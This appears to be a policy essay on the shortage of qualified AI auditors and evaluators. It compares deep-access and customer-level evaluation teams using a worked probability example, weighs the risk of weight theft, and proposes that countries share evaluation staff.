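Licences and boards can't achieve much if hardly anyone is able to do the audits. James and Chase Malackowski, two founders of an AI assurance company, argue in The Korea Times that the profession Illinois will require its auditors to come from doesn't yet exist. They say accounting firms know how to check a company against a written standard but don't yet combine this with expertise in frontier models. Specialised laboratories have that expertise, but they test models instead of certifying compliance, and many have research ties to the companies they would examine. The Malackowskis hope to sell this service, so they have a reason to stress the shortage, but their description matches the small number of names that keep appearing in this field.

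Governments, developers and evaluators are also hiring from the same small group of qualified people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency services office.

The range of skills required makes this harder. Guidelines from the Center for Democracy and Technology, described by Jefferson Public Radio, call for experts in subjects from cybersecurity to mental health. Matt O'Shaughnessy, who helped write them, says companies tend to do the minimum when they are assessed only because the law requires it. An agency that suddenly made audits compulsory for every developer might therefore get many superficial ones.

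With so few evaluators, an agency must choose between giving deep access to a handful and shallow access to many. Suppose a team with deep access finds 60% of the dangerous capabilities that are present, while a team with only the access a customer has finds 20%. Five customer-level teams would together find 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) if their misses were independent, but 44% if there were a 50% chance that all five missed the same things. Teams with the same limited access probably miss many of the same things, which favours the single team with deep access. More teams with deep access would find more, but each would add to the risk that the model's weights are stolen. If that risk is 1% a year for each team, it is about 5% for five teams.

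For a model near an important threshold, the best choice is probably two or three specialist teams with deep access and different methods, plus a larger group that can query the model before release. The larger group will have unusual ideas that the specialists don't, and the specialists can follow up the promising ones with tools that only they should have. Members of the larger group also gain experience, so some could later take over the deep work.

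Countries can share the few experts they have. Nearly 30 have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluations, and British and American testers have already assessed one Chinese model together. A country that can't afford its own AISI could lend two engineers to an existing one for a year, and they would return as officials who know what a careful test looks like.
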